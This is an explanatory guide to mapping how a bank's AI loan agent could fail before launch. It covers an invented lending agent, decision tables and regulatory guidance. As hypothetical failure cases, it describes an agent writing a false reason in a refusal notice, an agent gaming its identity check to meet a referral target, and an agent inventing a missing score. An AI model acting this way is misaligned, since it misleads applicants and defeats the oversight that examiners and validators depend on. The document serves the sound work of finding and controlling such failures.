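# Mapping how AI agents can fail before banks deploy them: methods and limits

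## AI agents in banks and the ways they can fail

An AI agent is a system built on a language model, a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to produce text in reply to text. The agent plans steps and acts through software tools with limited human involvement. In a bank, these tools might pull a credit report, freeze a card or send a payment. Mapping an agent's failures before launch means listing the specific ways it could go wrong and deciding what to do about each. The methods come mostly from safety engineering and from banks' experience with quantitative models.

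Banks used artificial intelligence in lending well before agents existed. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, describes banks scoring credit with decision trees and neural networks in its consultation report *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026). The banks built some of these models in-house and bought others. A credit-scoring model takes facts about an applicant and returns a score. A person or another system collects the facts and acts on the score.

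A fixed automated workflow does take actions, such as fetching the report, comparing the score with a threshold and sending an offer or a refusal. But a programmer wrote every branch in advance, so the same input always takes the same path, and an engineer can point to the line of code that produced the result.

An AI agent's model receives its instructions, the case and a list of tools, and writes a request to use one of the tools. The surrounding software, which engineers call the harness, runs the tool and adds the result to the model's input. The model then writes its next request, and the cycle repeats until the case is closed. Mondaq's *Frontier AI And Cyber Resilience*, which is about cyber defence, counts the tools, workflows, controls and data around the model as part of the harness, and reports that firms found the harness mattered more to their results than the model did. Many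 failures are likely to occur in the harness too.

Because the agent chooses its own steps, it can take different steps for two nearly identical applications, and no reviewer can see every possible sequence in a diagram. If the model misreads an income early on, the wrong figure stays in the text that every later step relies on. The agent's tools also have effects outside the agent that can be hard to undo. A bank can easily recompute a wrong score, but it cannot unsend a refusal, and recovering money it has already lent is slow and uncertain.

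AI agents pose a problem for model risk management, the established process by which banks validate, approve and monitor quantitative models. In late 2025 the Bank of England held three roundtables with UK banks and insurers. According to its *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026), several participants thought traditional validation would stop being viable as agents spread, because it relies on understanding how a model's inputs map to its outputs. Some wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and guardrails around the whole system. These are the opinions of unnamed participants at three meetings, but validation is part of their work.

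Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) summarises a November 2026 speech by Jonathan Hall, an outgoing member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee. Hall argued that agents may bring a "new age of delegation", but that banks have always run the risk that whoever acts for them pursues something other than what they wanted. Human loan officers pose this risk too, but an agent's mistakes can affect more cases. An officer who misreads payslips does so only on her own cases, whereas a single agent can repeat the same misreading across all the loan applications the bank receives.

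### The loan agent

In an invented example, a US bank's agent decides 2,000 personal loan applications a month, each for up to $15,000, so the requests total at most $30 million a month. The agent has eight tools.

| Tool | What it does | What it leaves behind |
|---|---|---|
| Read application | Opens the form and the uploaded documents | Nothing outside the agent |
| Pull credit report | Fetches the applicant's debts and payment history from a credit bureau | An enquiry on the applicant's credit file |
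| Verify identity | Compares the applicant's details with outside records | A logged check |
| Verify income | Compares the stated income with payroll records | A logged check |
| Calculate ratio | Divides monthly debt payments by monthly income before tax (the debt-to-income ratio) | Nothing outside the agent |
| Approve | Enters an approval in the bank's lending system, which issues the contract and pays out | A debt for the customer, money out of the bank |
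| Decline | Sends a refusal with a notice of reasons | A refusal on which the customer may act |
| Refer | Puts the case in a human underwriter's queue | A case waiting for a person |

The agent has no tool for setting interest rates, changing its own rules or reversing a decision. Its written procedure has four rules:

1. If identity is not verified, refer and stop.
2. If income is verified and the ratio is at or below 40%, approve.
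3. If the amount is over $10,000, refer.
4. If income is verified and the ratio is over 40%, decline.

The head of personal lending wrote the agent's rules and is responsible for its results. Engineers turned the rules into instructions for the model and maintain its tools. When the agent hands over a case, which is called a referral, an underwriter decides it. A validator from model risk management, who does not report to the lending business, must approve the agent before it runs. Applicants supply the documents, and a few of them lie.

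### One application, and five places where it can go wrong

A woman applies for $8,000, states an income of $5,000 a month and uploads two payslips (all figures in her case are invented). The agent reads the form and requests the identity check, which confirms her identity, so rule 1 does not apply. The agent then pulls her credit report, which lists debts costing her $1,750 a month, and requests the income check, which confirms the $5,000. The agent passes both figures to the calculator, which divides 1,750 by 5,000 and returns 35%. Rule 2 therefore applies, and rule 3 does not, because $8,000 is under the $10,000 line. The agent calls the approve tool, and the lending system issues a contract and pays out the money without any employee having looked at the case. The bank's log holds the tool calls, their results and any reasoning the model wrote out.

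The tools do not enforce that order. The agent could have pulled the credit report before checking her identity, and if she had been an impostor, the enquiry would have been recorded on another person's credit file.

The written procedure can be flawed before the agent acts on it. If she had asked for $12,000, the agent would have had to approve the request under rule 2 and refer it under rule 3, so the bank could not have faulted it for doing either.

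Suppose next that the income check returns a salary of $3,500 and a one-off bonus of $1,500. The model adds them, treats $5,000 as her monthly income and approves. On the salary alone her ratio is 50%, and rule 4 requires a refusal. This is a failure of the model's judgement, since a competent underwriter would not count a single bonus as monthly pay. One could also blame the rules, which never define income. It is often hard to tell whether a vague rule or poor judgement caused a failure, but including the case in a failure list matters more than putting it under the right heading.

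Tools can fail more simply, by returning incomplete data. Her credit report might omit a $400-a-month car loan because the lender was late reporting it, in which case her real ratio is 43%. The agent would apply the rules correctly to the wrong number, and its log would look normal.

The human reviewer is the fourth place where the process can fail. Suppose the agent refers a $12,000 application to an underwriter who has 30 referrals to clear that day (also invented). She reads the agent's fluent, favourable summary and approves the application without opening the payslips, so a person has made the decision only formally. Participants in the Bank of England roundtables had this sort of arrangement in mind when they said that agents strain the idea of a "human-in-the-loop".

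In the last case, the failure occurs even though no one is careless. The agent cannot verify an applicant's identity, so it refers the case and stops, as rule 1 requires. The referral form has fields for the amount and the documents but none for the reason for the referral. The underwriter receives a complete form, sees $12,000 and assumes the case was referred because of the amount. She calculates the ratio, finds that it is 35% and approves the loan. The bank has now lent $12,000 to someone who may be using a stolen name. The failure is in how the agent passes the case to the underwriter, so a reviewer who checks each part separately will probably miss it.

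### The terms

A failure mode is one specific way in which a step, component or decision can go wrong, such as a credit report omitting a debt. "The agent makes bad loans" is too broad to be a failure mode because nobody could design a test or a remedy for it.

A hazard is a state of the system that, under some conditions, leads to a loss for customers, the bank or the market. An outstanding loan to the woman whose real ratio is 43% is a hazard. Nobody has lost anything yet, and she may repay in full, but she is likely to default if her employer cuts her hours. The misread bonus and the missing car loan are separate failure modes that lead to the same hazard, a loan the borrower may not be able to afford, so fixing only one of them does not remove it.

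A control is anything that prevents, detects or limits a failure, such as the referral of loans over $10,000. The strongest controls are hard limits, which software outside the agent enforces and the agent cannot override. For example, the lending system might reject any approval above $15,000. An instruction telling the agent never to exceed $15,000 is also a control, but it works only as long as the model follows it.

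In a design review, a reviewer examines a system's documents, architecture and planned controls before it runs live. A reviewer who compares the referral form with rule 1 can see that the form has no place for the reason, without running the agent, but would struggle to predict from documents what the model will do with a bonus.

Residual risk is the risk that remains after controls are in place. Even when the referral rule and the $15,000 limit both work, the agent can approve an $8,000 loan based on an incorrect income figure. The bank has to decide how much of this risk it will accept.

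### How far banks have gone

Few financial firms have given an agent as much authority as the invented bank has. The best evidence is the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), the Bank's fourth survey with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which oversees how UK financial firms treat their customers. The two regulators published it on 26 October 2026, with answers from 196 banks, insurers, investment firms and others. Of these, 105 completed the full survey, which asked detailed questions about agents. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 80% of those 105 had deployed agents and another 14% planned to within a year.

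Most of these agents support decisions that people make and carry out. Eighty percent of firms used agents for decision support, 46% had agents that execute actions within predefined rules, and 22% had agents that need human approval for certain actions. These shares overlap because a firm can run several kinds of agent. Only 2%, or about two firms, reported broad autonomy, meaning agents that start and complete actions with limited human involvement at the time.

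The loan agent would probably fall among those that act within predefined rules, but its particular task puts it in a much smaller group. According to DIGIT, no more than 9% of firms use agents, or expect to in the coming year, for tasks such as executing trades, initiating payments or approving customer outcomes. The Financial Stability Board also describes banks as cautious about AI in core financial decisions. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades by itself, according to a Financial Times story relayed by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026). In its review of retail finance, *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)*, the FCA nonetheless expects AI to go further, initiating transactions and executing decisions "within agreed parameters".

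The 80% figure represents 84 firms, or 43% of the 196 that responded in some form. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) gives it as a share of "survey respondents" without the smaller base, so a reader could take it to mean nearly twice as many firms. Burges Salmon's *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* (2026) records that the survey closed on 31 July 2026 and that participation was voluntary, so firms with little to report may not have taken part. The answers were also self-reported. Legal 500 warns that the results cover the participants and not the whole sector, and that the rise in overall AI use from 75% in 2024 to 86% should be interpreted with care because both the respondents and the questions changed. The 80% is also a share of firms, so a firm with a single coding assistant counts as much as one with a hundred agents.

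Surveys elsewhere give much lower numbers. Hong Kong's securities regulator surveyed 20 large financial groups and their 78 licensed affiliates in July and August 2026 and found that 30% were using agentic AI, according to HK01's *代理型AI席捲金融業*. HK01's *GenAI港金融機構應用比例激增至90%* reports that another Hong Kong study, with fieldwork between January and July, found 13%. The samples differ, and firms may also define "agent" differently. It seems safe to say that agents are common in large financial firms but rarely have the power to decide a customer's loan. None of these surveys shows how common agents are among US banks.

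The UK answers on oversight are more relevant to the loan agent. Firms were better at checks before deployment than after it. DIGIT reports that 94% of the full-survey firms had firm-wide AI policies, but only around half monitored their systems on an ongoing basis, and a similar share reviewed them periodically. Lewis Silkin adds that 77% relied on deep technical understanding for the systems they built themselves, against 24% for those they bought. For the most important bought systems, 81% relied on the vendor's assurances and the contract. A bank that rents its agent's language model from a supplier is likely to be in that position, and its failure list should include the supplier changing the model. In the UK, the FCA holds the firm and its senior managers responsible whether the system is built or bought, according to The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms*.

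### The order of work

The bank first describes the agent's tools, authority and rules, and the people around it, in at least as much detail as is given here for the loan agent. It then checks that the written procedure is complete and consistent, and that the agent's instructions match it. The bank has to do this before listing failures, because while rules 2 and 3 conflict on a $12,000 loan, nobody can say which outcome would be a failure.

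The bank next lists the ways the agent can fail. With failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), the team goes through the steps and identifies how each can fail, with what causes and effects. With System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), it looks for decisions and feedback that can lead to a hazard even when no part is broken, as with the referral form. The bank then tests the agent to see which of the listed failures it produces and how often, and judges how much the list has probably missed. Finally, it decides whether to launch the agent and with what limits. In practice, when a test turns up an unlisted failure, the team goes back to the list and sometimes to the rules.

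## What regulators expect before an agent goes live

No US regulator has published a list of tests that an AI agent must pass before a bank launches it. Lending law applies in full to the loan agent, but the main guidance on models does not cover agents. The most detailed document on agents is written for examiners, the officials who inspect banks, so the bank has to work out for itself most of what it should be able to show.

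### The US guidance on models

For fifteen years, SR 11-7, a 2011 Federal Reserve letter, shaped how US banks validated their models. On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced it with SR 26-2. The new text appears in the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*. At the same time the OCC (2026) withdrew several older documents, including 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models.

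Under SR 26-2, validation generally happens before a model's first use. It includes assessing conceptual soundness, meaning whether the model's design suits its purpose. Validators examine the modelling choices, assumptions, data and developers' tests. With a credit score, they can ask why each variable should predict repayment. Nobody can do this for each of the billions of numbers inside a language model, but the agencies accept other evidence where theory is impractical, such as comparisons between models. The invented bank's validator could give the agent and two experienced underwriters the same 200 closed applications (an invented number) and study every disagreement.

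Outcomes analysis compares a model's outputs with what later happened. For a loan, the obvious outcome is repayment, which takes months or years to observe, so before launch the bank can only test the agent on old cases. Repayment is also an incomplete measure, because the bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, and a customer may repay a loan that the agent approved by mistake, for example after misreading a bonus as salary. The bank should therefore also check whether each decision was correct given the facts available at the time.

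The agencies also want "effective challenge", which means objective experts criticise the model and can get it changed. These experts need relevant knowledge, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the bank for others to act on their findings. The loan agent's validator has some independence because she does not report to the lending business. But the agencies say the quality of validation depends on its rigour, not on reporting lines. If she knows credit scores but not language models, or if the launch date is fixed before she starts, her approval gives little assurance.

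The agencies concede that "material model risk can remain" even after all this. They advise users to understand a model's limitations, monitor its performance and supplement its output with other information. The validator's approval is therefore not evidence that the failure list is complete.

SR 26-2 is not binding, and the agencies state that failing to follow it will not lead to supervisory criticism. They can still act against a bank that breaks the law, or that engages in unsafe or unsound practices because it managed model risk badly. They expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with over $30 billion in assets.

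In footnote 3, the agencies exclude generative and agentic AI from the guidance because they consider both "novel and rapidly evolving". They still expect a bank to use its risk management and governance to determine suitable controls for any system the guidance does not cover.

For the loan agent, the footnote is only one of several exclusions. SR 26-2 does not count simple arithmetic as a model, so the debt-to-income calculator is excluded. It also excludes rule-based processes with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. That probably covers the four written rules, unless the bank derived the 40% limit from data on defaults. A system that decides up to $30 million of loan requests a month may therefore contain nothing that counts as a model under the guidance, while a statistical forecast of how much cash a branch needs probably counts as one. The American Banker opinion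 article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* makes the broader complaint that bankers must sort out agentic AI for themselves.

### What US examiners ask about agents

Examiners were asking about AI well before the OCC published anything specific to agents. CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*, a Reuters report of 12 June 2026, describes routine examinations in which the OCC and the Federal Reserve asked banks to map their use of AI in higher-risk areas, including lending and identity checks. They also asked about "kill switches", which let staff stop a system at once. One of their main concerns was that a system might take actions or access data beyond what the bank intended.

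By October the three agencies were asking about agents directly. According to Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026), another Reuters report, they asked what limits banks place on agents, how banks monitor and approve an agent's actions, and whether banks can trace and audit its decisions. They also asked what prevents an agent from exceeding its authority, whether people remain involved in key decisions, and how the bank can shut the agent down. The sources were anonymous and said the questions centred on uses such as cyber defence, so the list is only an indication of what a lender might face.

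A bank can still easily turn this into work to do before launch. The invented bank could ask someone outside the project to reconstruct ten of the agent's trial decisions from the log alone. It could also time how long staff take to stop the agent, and check whether they can find the applications left half-finished.

In April the OCC said that the three agencies planned a formal request for information on banks' use of AI, including agents. Such a request collects comments and imposes no rules. The agencies do not appear to have issued it. In mid-October they were still gathering information from banks directly, and the law firm Steptoe's account of recent regulatory steps, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), does not mention the request. The FDIC has published a request that mentions agentic AI, but it concerns the FDIC's examinations of banks'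 information technology, according to FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*.

The OCC then went further than the other two agencies. On 4 November it issued *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners. "Super intelligence" is the US government's new name for artificial intelligence, so the framework applies to ordinary systems like the loan agent. It includes credit decisions among the uses it covers and has sixteen components, from data governance to internal audit.

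The component on purpose matters most for mapping failures. Before deployment, a bank may document what an agent is and is not designed to do, which systems it may reach, what actions it may take and when a person must step in. The law firm Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026) quotes the OCC's suggestion that banks state these boundaries "in terms that can be tested". For example, anyone can test "The agent never requests a credit report before the identity check has succeeded" by looking for exceptions in the log, but "The agent supports fair and efficient lending" is not testable.

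The OCC adds that a bank may treat an action outside the approved purpose as a control failure even if the result looks reasonable. For example, suppose a bank has approved its loan agent to pull a credit report only after checking the applicant's identity. If the agent pulls the report first, that is a failure and belongs on the list, even if the agent correctly approves the loan and nobody loses anything.

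The framework also sorts uses of AI into four tiers of risk. Steptoe lists the seven factors it uses: the consequences of a decision, its reversibility, the impact on customers or finances, the system's autonomy, the sensitivity of the data, how explainable the output is, and where the system came from. The top tier, according to National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems*, is for critical uses with partial or full autonomy and a high impact on consumers or finances. The loan agent, which approves and refuses loans on its own, would probably fall in or near that tier.

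An agent's technical sophistication matters less than what it has the power to do. The OCC gives the example of a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions, which could be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. By this reasoning, choosing a less capable language model would not make the invented bank's agent much safer. Removing its approve tool, so that it could only recommend, would lower the risk far more.

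A recommendation lowers the risk only if the person who receives it can judge it. The OCC distinguishes a human "in the loop", who approves an action before it happens, from a human "on the loop", who watches and can intervene. Steptoe points out that both need enough information, authority and practical ability to act. The underwriter with 30 referrals to clear has the authority but not the time, and she also lacks the information when the referral form omits the reason. A bank that tells an examiner "a human reviews these cases" should expect the examiner to ask how many cases there are, how long each review takes and how often the reviewer disagrees with the agent.

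According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the OCC considers some principles of model risk management useful for agents too, as long as banks adapt them to systems that change often or give different answers to the same input. This partly fills the gap left by footnote 3. Steptoe reports a related warning that validating an agent once before launch may not be enough when a supplier can update the model or someone can edit its instructions.

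The framework creates no new requirements, and the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. It mostly uses the verbs "may" and "could". But an examiner who has read it will probably ask about the subjects it covers, and Steptoe advises banks to have their risk assessments, limits on autonomy, test results and override procedures ready. State examiners have had a similar AI framework since September, when the Conference of State Bank Supervisors issued its own.

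### The duty to explain a refusal

Regulation B is a binding rule that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the federal law against discrimination in lending. It applies to a credit refusal whether a person, a formula or an agent made the decision. Steptoe notes that using AI does not by itself change consumer protection law.

The regulation gives a lender 30 days from receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses, it must either state the specific, principal reasons or tell the applicant that she has a right to ask for them. It may not simply say that she fell short of its internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score. Under the official commentary, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered. Because the loan agent also relies on credit reports, the Fair Credit Reporting Act separately requires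 the bank to name the credit bureau when a report contributed to a refusal.

Fixed rules make this duty fairly easy to meet. If the agent declines under rule 4, the reason is that the applicant's debts are too high in relation to her income. A language model makes the duty harder to meet, because it can write a plausible reason that had no part in its decision. Suppose an applicant has a verified debt-to-income ratio of 38%, and one of her uploaded letters mentions that her employer is reorganising. The agent takes this to mean she will soon lose her job and declines her application, but it writes in the notice that her debts are too high in relation to her income. That reason is false, but it is specific and familiar, so a reviewer who reads only the notices would not catch it.

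The bank can prevent this error with a hard limit. The lending system could write the notice from the verified figures instead of the agent doing so, and reject any decline under rule 4 when the ratio is 40% or less. To find subtler errors, the validator would need to compare a sample of notices with the complete case files.

The bank can also miss the 30-day deadline when the agent does nothing wrong, which makes this failure easy to overlook. The agent refers a completed application to the underwriters and stops, as instructed, but the case may then wait in their queue past the deadline. Before launch, the bank should know how many referrals its underwriters can handle and what alerts them when a case is close to the deadline. Steptoe also recommends checking whether the bank could identify the affected customers and reconstruct what happened if it discovered an error later. For the loan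 agent, this means keeping the figures and instructions behind every refusal and a copy of the notice.

### The Financial Stability Board's final report

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) published the final version of its sound practices on 15 October 2026, replacing the June draft. The FSB states that its work has no legal force, and it did not intend to set an international standard, according to a law firm's note on the draft (Orrick, 2026). The report still matters because the FSB's members include the central banks and regulators that write rules.

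The FSB's twelve practices cover a system's life from the first idea to retirement. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) quotes one that calls for "systematic assessment of the materiality and risks" of each use of AI "at inception and thereafter". At inception, the invented bank has not yet built the agent and can still easily decide that it should only make recommendations and not approve loans. The assessment has to continue after that because, as the FSB observes, an agent's actions and capabilities can change when it gains new tools or receives new prompts. If the bank later gave the loan agent a tool for setting interest rates, the old assessment would no longer describe the system.

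The FSB strengthened its advice on agents after the consultation. According to a Reuters report carried by CNA, firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval, and higher-risk uses call for more intensive oversight. InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026), a Greek account of the report, adds that the right level of oversight also depends on the system's autonomy and complexity, and on how well people can explain its workings.

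The loan agent already has two triggers, an unverified identity and an amount over $10,000. Both are clear, but the amount is a crude measure of risk. A $9,000 application with three irregular sources of income is more likely to go wrong than a $12,000 one from a salaried applicant with few debts, yet only the second goes to an underwriter. Better triggers might include income that varies from month to month, or documents that don't match payroll records. Each extra trigger lengthens the underwriters' queue, so the bank has to choose the ones that catch the most serious errors with the fewest referrals.

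The FSB's June draft suggested that firms treat AI systems as "synthetic employees". The FSB dropped this and now says that agents "do not reason like humans" and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. The change affects how a bank looks for failures. A manager who thinks of the agent as a new employee will look for the mistakes new employees make, such as overlooking a document. She may also assume that the agent understands what a rule is for.

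Suppose the bank tells the loan agent to keep referrals below 20% of cases (an invented target). An employee would know not to meet the target by weakening the identity check, but the agent might repeat a failed check with slightly different spellings of the applicant's name until one passes. It would have literally followed rule 1, since the last check did verify an identity. The team is more likely to think of this failure if it asks how else the agent could satisfy each instruction.

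Opinions differ on how much structure a bank's evidence should have. The Global Financial Markets Association, a trade body for large financial firms, welcomed the FSB's leadership in a July letter responding to the June draft and pressed for flexibility (GFMA, 2026). Certavixx, a vendor with a commercial interest in the outcome, called instead for a structured assurance case. This is a written argument that a system is acceptably safe, in which each claim is supported by narrower claims and ultimately by evidence.

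For the loan agent, the top claim might be that the bank never pays out a loan to someone whose identity it has not verified. Two narrower claims would support it. The first is that the lending system rejects any approval without a successful identity check, which test results could support. The second is that underwriters always see why the agent referred a case. This is false because the referral form has no field for the reason. Writing out the argument would expose the gap, while a folder of policies and test reports might not.

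The argument for flexibility is that banks' agents differ greatly in what they can do, and that a mandatory format encourages people to fill it in without thinking. A weak assurance case can look as convincing as a strong one. Writing one would probably be wasted effort for a low-risk drafting assistant, but a short assurance case for each of the worst losses seems worth the time for an agent that lends money. The FSB's practices leave the choice to the bank.

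### The United Kingdom, the European Union and Singapore

UK supervisors define models more broadly than their US counterparts. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, published supervisory statement SS1/23 in 2023. The statement covers identifying models and classifying their risk, governance, development and use, independent validation, and what to do when a model performs poorly. It applies to banks that have permission to use their own models to calculate their capital requirements.

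SS1/23 has no equivalent of footnote 3. Its definition of a model allows for qualitative outputs, which could include an agent's decision to approve or refuse. The PRA also asks banks to consider applying parts of model risk management to complex rule-based methods that have a material effect on business decisions. A UK bank would struggle to argue that the loan agent falls outside its model risk framework, though SS1/23 sets expectations rather than rules. UK firms at the Bank of England's roundtables doubted whether traditional validation can work for agents, and those doubts are more pressing when the framework applies to agents.

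The FCA followed with observations of good and poor practice on 19 October 2026. The FCA holds senior managers responsible for an agent, so they have a personal reason to ask for the failure list before approving its launch.

In the EU, the AI Act goes further and makes risk management a legal duty for high-risk systems, which include those that assess the creditworthiness of individuals. Article 9 requires the provider to identify and analyse the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse. The provider must then adopt measures against them, judge whether the residual risk is acceptable, and test the system against metrics set in advance before it goes into service. A bank that builds its own lending agent on a rented language model would probably be the provider of that agent.

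EU lawmakers have postponed these duties for credit scoring to 2 December 2027. The duties would not apply to the invented bank as long as it lends only to people in the United States. Article 9 still describes the work of mapping failures more closely than anything else in these laws and guidance documents, and a US bank could use it as an outline.

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) proposed guidelines on AI risk management in November 2025. Under the proposal, financial firms would keep an inventory of their AI systems and assess each system's risk, considering its impact, its complexity and how heavily the firm relies on it. They would also apply controls throughout each system's life. MAS also backs MindForge, an industry project that produced a toolkit in March 2026 to help firms put such principles into practice.

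### What to have ready before launch

SR 26-2, Regulation B, SS1/23 and Article 9 do not name FMEA, STPA or any other method of hazard analysis. Neither do the titles of the OCC's sixteen components or the published accounts of the FSB's twelve practices. A bank can therefore choose its own method, but it cannot defend a poor list of failures by saying that a regulator prescribed the format.

| Source | Force | What it asks for before launch |
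|---|---|---|
| SR 26-2, from the Federal Reserve, OCC and FDIC | Guidance; excludes agents | Validation of design and performance, with effective challenge; for agents, controls that the bank's own governance determines |
| OCC framework | Guide for examiners; no duties for banks | A testable statement of purpose, a risk classification, and testing and human oversight in proportion to the consequences |
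| Regulation B | Binding law | A process that gives applicants accurate, specific reasons for a refusal, on time |
| FSB final report | Not binding | A risk assessment at inception, and clear triggers for human approval |
| PRA, SS1/23 | Supervisory expectation for certain UK banks | Risk classification and independent validation |
| FCA | Existing UK rules, with observations on practice | A firm and senior managers who answer for the agent |
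| EU AI Act, Article 9 | Binding law; applies to credit scoring from 2 December 2027 | Analysis of foreseeable risks, measures against them, tests against preset metrics, and a judgement on residual risk |
| MAS guidelines, as proposed in November 2025 | Guidelines | An inventory, a risk assessment of each system, and controls throughout its life |

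## Checking the written procedure and its translation into the agent

A procedure encoding check answers two questions. Does the written procedure give exactly one outcome for every case, and do the agent's instructions, code and tool permissions match it? Staff can do this work before anyone runs the agent, in six steps:

1. Collect the written procedure and watch what staff actually do.
2. Split the procedure into conditions, actions, exceptions and required order.
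3. Build a decision table, which lists every combination of conditions and the outcome of each.
4. Look for combinations with no outcome, combinations with conflicting outcomes, and rules that can never apply.
5. Trace each rule to the part of the prompt, code or tool permissions that carries it out.
6. Have the procedure's owner sign the result.

### Collecting and splitting the procedure

A standard operating procedure, or SOP, is a written set of steps for routine work. It usually omits things that experienced staff know, which an agent then has to guess. *SOP-Bench* (Nandi, Datta and colleagues, 2025) reproduces part of a Texas health centre's procedure for registering patients. Staff must verify insurance three to seven days before the appointment and, in a later step, before check-in. Neither step includes instructions for doing so, and it is unclear why there are two. The researchers,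 who work at Amazon, say such gaps are common in industrial procedures.

At the invented bank, an analyst could spend a few days with the underwriters and compare, say, 50 closed applications with the four rules. Suppose she finds that underwriters phone the employer when payroll records are missing, and that they treat a loan of exactly $10,000 as large. The phone call may be a good practice that nobody wrote down. The treatment of $10,000 loans contradicts rule 3, which covers only larger amounts. She should take both findings to the head of personal lending, because copying every habit into the agent would also copy the shortcuts.

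She then splits the rules into parts. The four conditions are whether identity is verified, whether income is verified, whether the ratio is at or below 40%, and whether the amount is over $10,000. The three final actions are approve, decline and refer. The rules contain no exceptions, and the only instruction about order is the word "stop" in rule 1.

For each condition, the analyst also writes down which tool supplies the answer and what counts as a yes. In doing so, she is likely to notice vague wording. For example, "Income verified" could mean that payroll records match the stated income to the dollar, or within 5%, or only that the applicant has a job.

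### The sixteen cases

Four yes-or-no conditions give 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 cases. The eight with an unverified identity share one row below because rule 1 ends all of them before any other rule applies.

| Case | Identity verified | Income verified | Ratio at or below 40% | Amount over $10,000 | Rules that apply | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–8 | No | Yes or no | Yes or no | Yes or no | 1 | Refer |
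| 9 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | 2 | Approve |
| 10 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 2 and 3 | Conflict: approve or refer |
| 11 | Yes | Yes | No | No | 4 | Decline |
| 12 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | 3 and 4 | Conflict: refer or decline |
| 13 | Yes | No | Yes | No | None | No outcome |
| 14 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | 3 | Refer |
| 15 | Yes | No | No | No | None | No outcome |
| 16 | Yes | No | No | Yes | 3 | Refer |

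Cases 13 and 15 are small loans to people whose income the bank could not verify. An ordinary program would probably halt or do nothing in these cases, and somebody would notice. A language model is more likely to take a reasonable-looking action, and it may take a different one for the next applicant in the same position.

Cases 10 and 12 are large loans with verified income. Two careful engineers could program the agent to handle case 10 differently. One has the agent apply only the first rule that fits, so it approves every large loan with an acceptable ratio, and rule 3 sends underwriters only the large loans that rule 2 did not approve. The other notices that only rule 1 tells the agent to stop, so her agent applies rule 2 and then rule 3, which means it pays out the loan before asking an underwriter whether to approve it. If 300 applications a month fall into case 10, at an average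 of $12,500 (both figures are invented), the choice between these readings affects $3.75 million of lending a month.

The table also shows that the ratio means little in cases 13 to 16, because without a verified income the calculator can only use the figure the applicant typed in.

Yes-or-no conditions leave out the case where a tool returns nothing. In a content-moderation task studied by Nandi and colleagues, the agent sometimes made up a user's trust score between 0 and 100 when the function that calculated it failed. Adding "no answer" as a possible result of the identity and income checks raises the number of cases from 16 to 36 (3 × 3 × 2 × 2). The analyst can avoid most of the extra rows by wording the rules so that anything other than a confirmed match counts as unverified.

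She should also test the boundaries. An applicant with monthly debts of $2,020 and a monthly income of $5,000 has a ratio of 40.4%, so rule 4 declines the application. If the calculator rounds to whole numbers, it returns 40%, and rule 2 approves the application.

### Repairing the rules

The analyst can find the gaps and conflicts, but the head of personal lending has to settle them, because each answer is lending policy. Suppose she wants a person to decide every large loan and every loan without a verified income. The repaired rules are:

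1. Unless the identity check has returned a match, refer and stop.
2. If the amount is over $10,000, refer and stop.
3. Unless the income check has returned a match, refer and stop.
4. If the ratio, calculated from the verified income, is at or below 40%, approve. Otherwise, decline.

Each of the 16 cases now has one outcome. Fourteen lead to a referral, one to an approval and one to a refusal, although most applications may well fall into the approval and refusal cases.

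The repairs have drawbacks. If 12% of applications are small loans with unverified income (an invented share), the new rule 3 adds 240 referrals a month to the underwriters' queue. Rule 2 sends large loans to underwriters before the agent has checked income, so the underwriters must check it themselves unless the owner asks the agent to gather the figures first. The agent also now refers cases for three reasons, which makes it more important to add a field for the reason to the referral form.

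Later edits can also create rules that never apply. Suppose the bank decides to refuse large loans automatically when the ratio is over 40%, and an engineer adds this as rule 5. The new rule has no effect, because rule 2 already refers every large loan to an underwriter and ends the procedure there. No error appears, so the owner believes that the agent refuses these applications, while underwriters keep receiving them and may approve some.

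In *One Step at a Time*, Schabert and Peters (2026) found two tests in the wrong order in a customer-service procedure. The agent checked whether to escalate a complaint before checking whether it had been resolved, so it escalated cases it should have closed. The mistake contributed to a 14-point loss of accuracy in pilot runs of their method, and correcting the order cut the loss to 4 points. They found the mistake in logs of failed runs, but a decision table might have exposed it before the first run.

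### Rules about order and timing

A decision table treats every condition as already settled, so it cannot express a rule such as "never approve before identity is verified". In the original rule 1, "If identity is not verified" could mean that the check failed or that nobody has run it yet. If it means only that the check failed, an agent that never runs the check breaks no rule.

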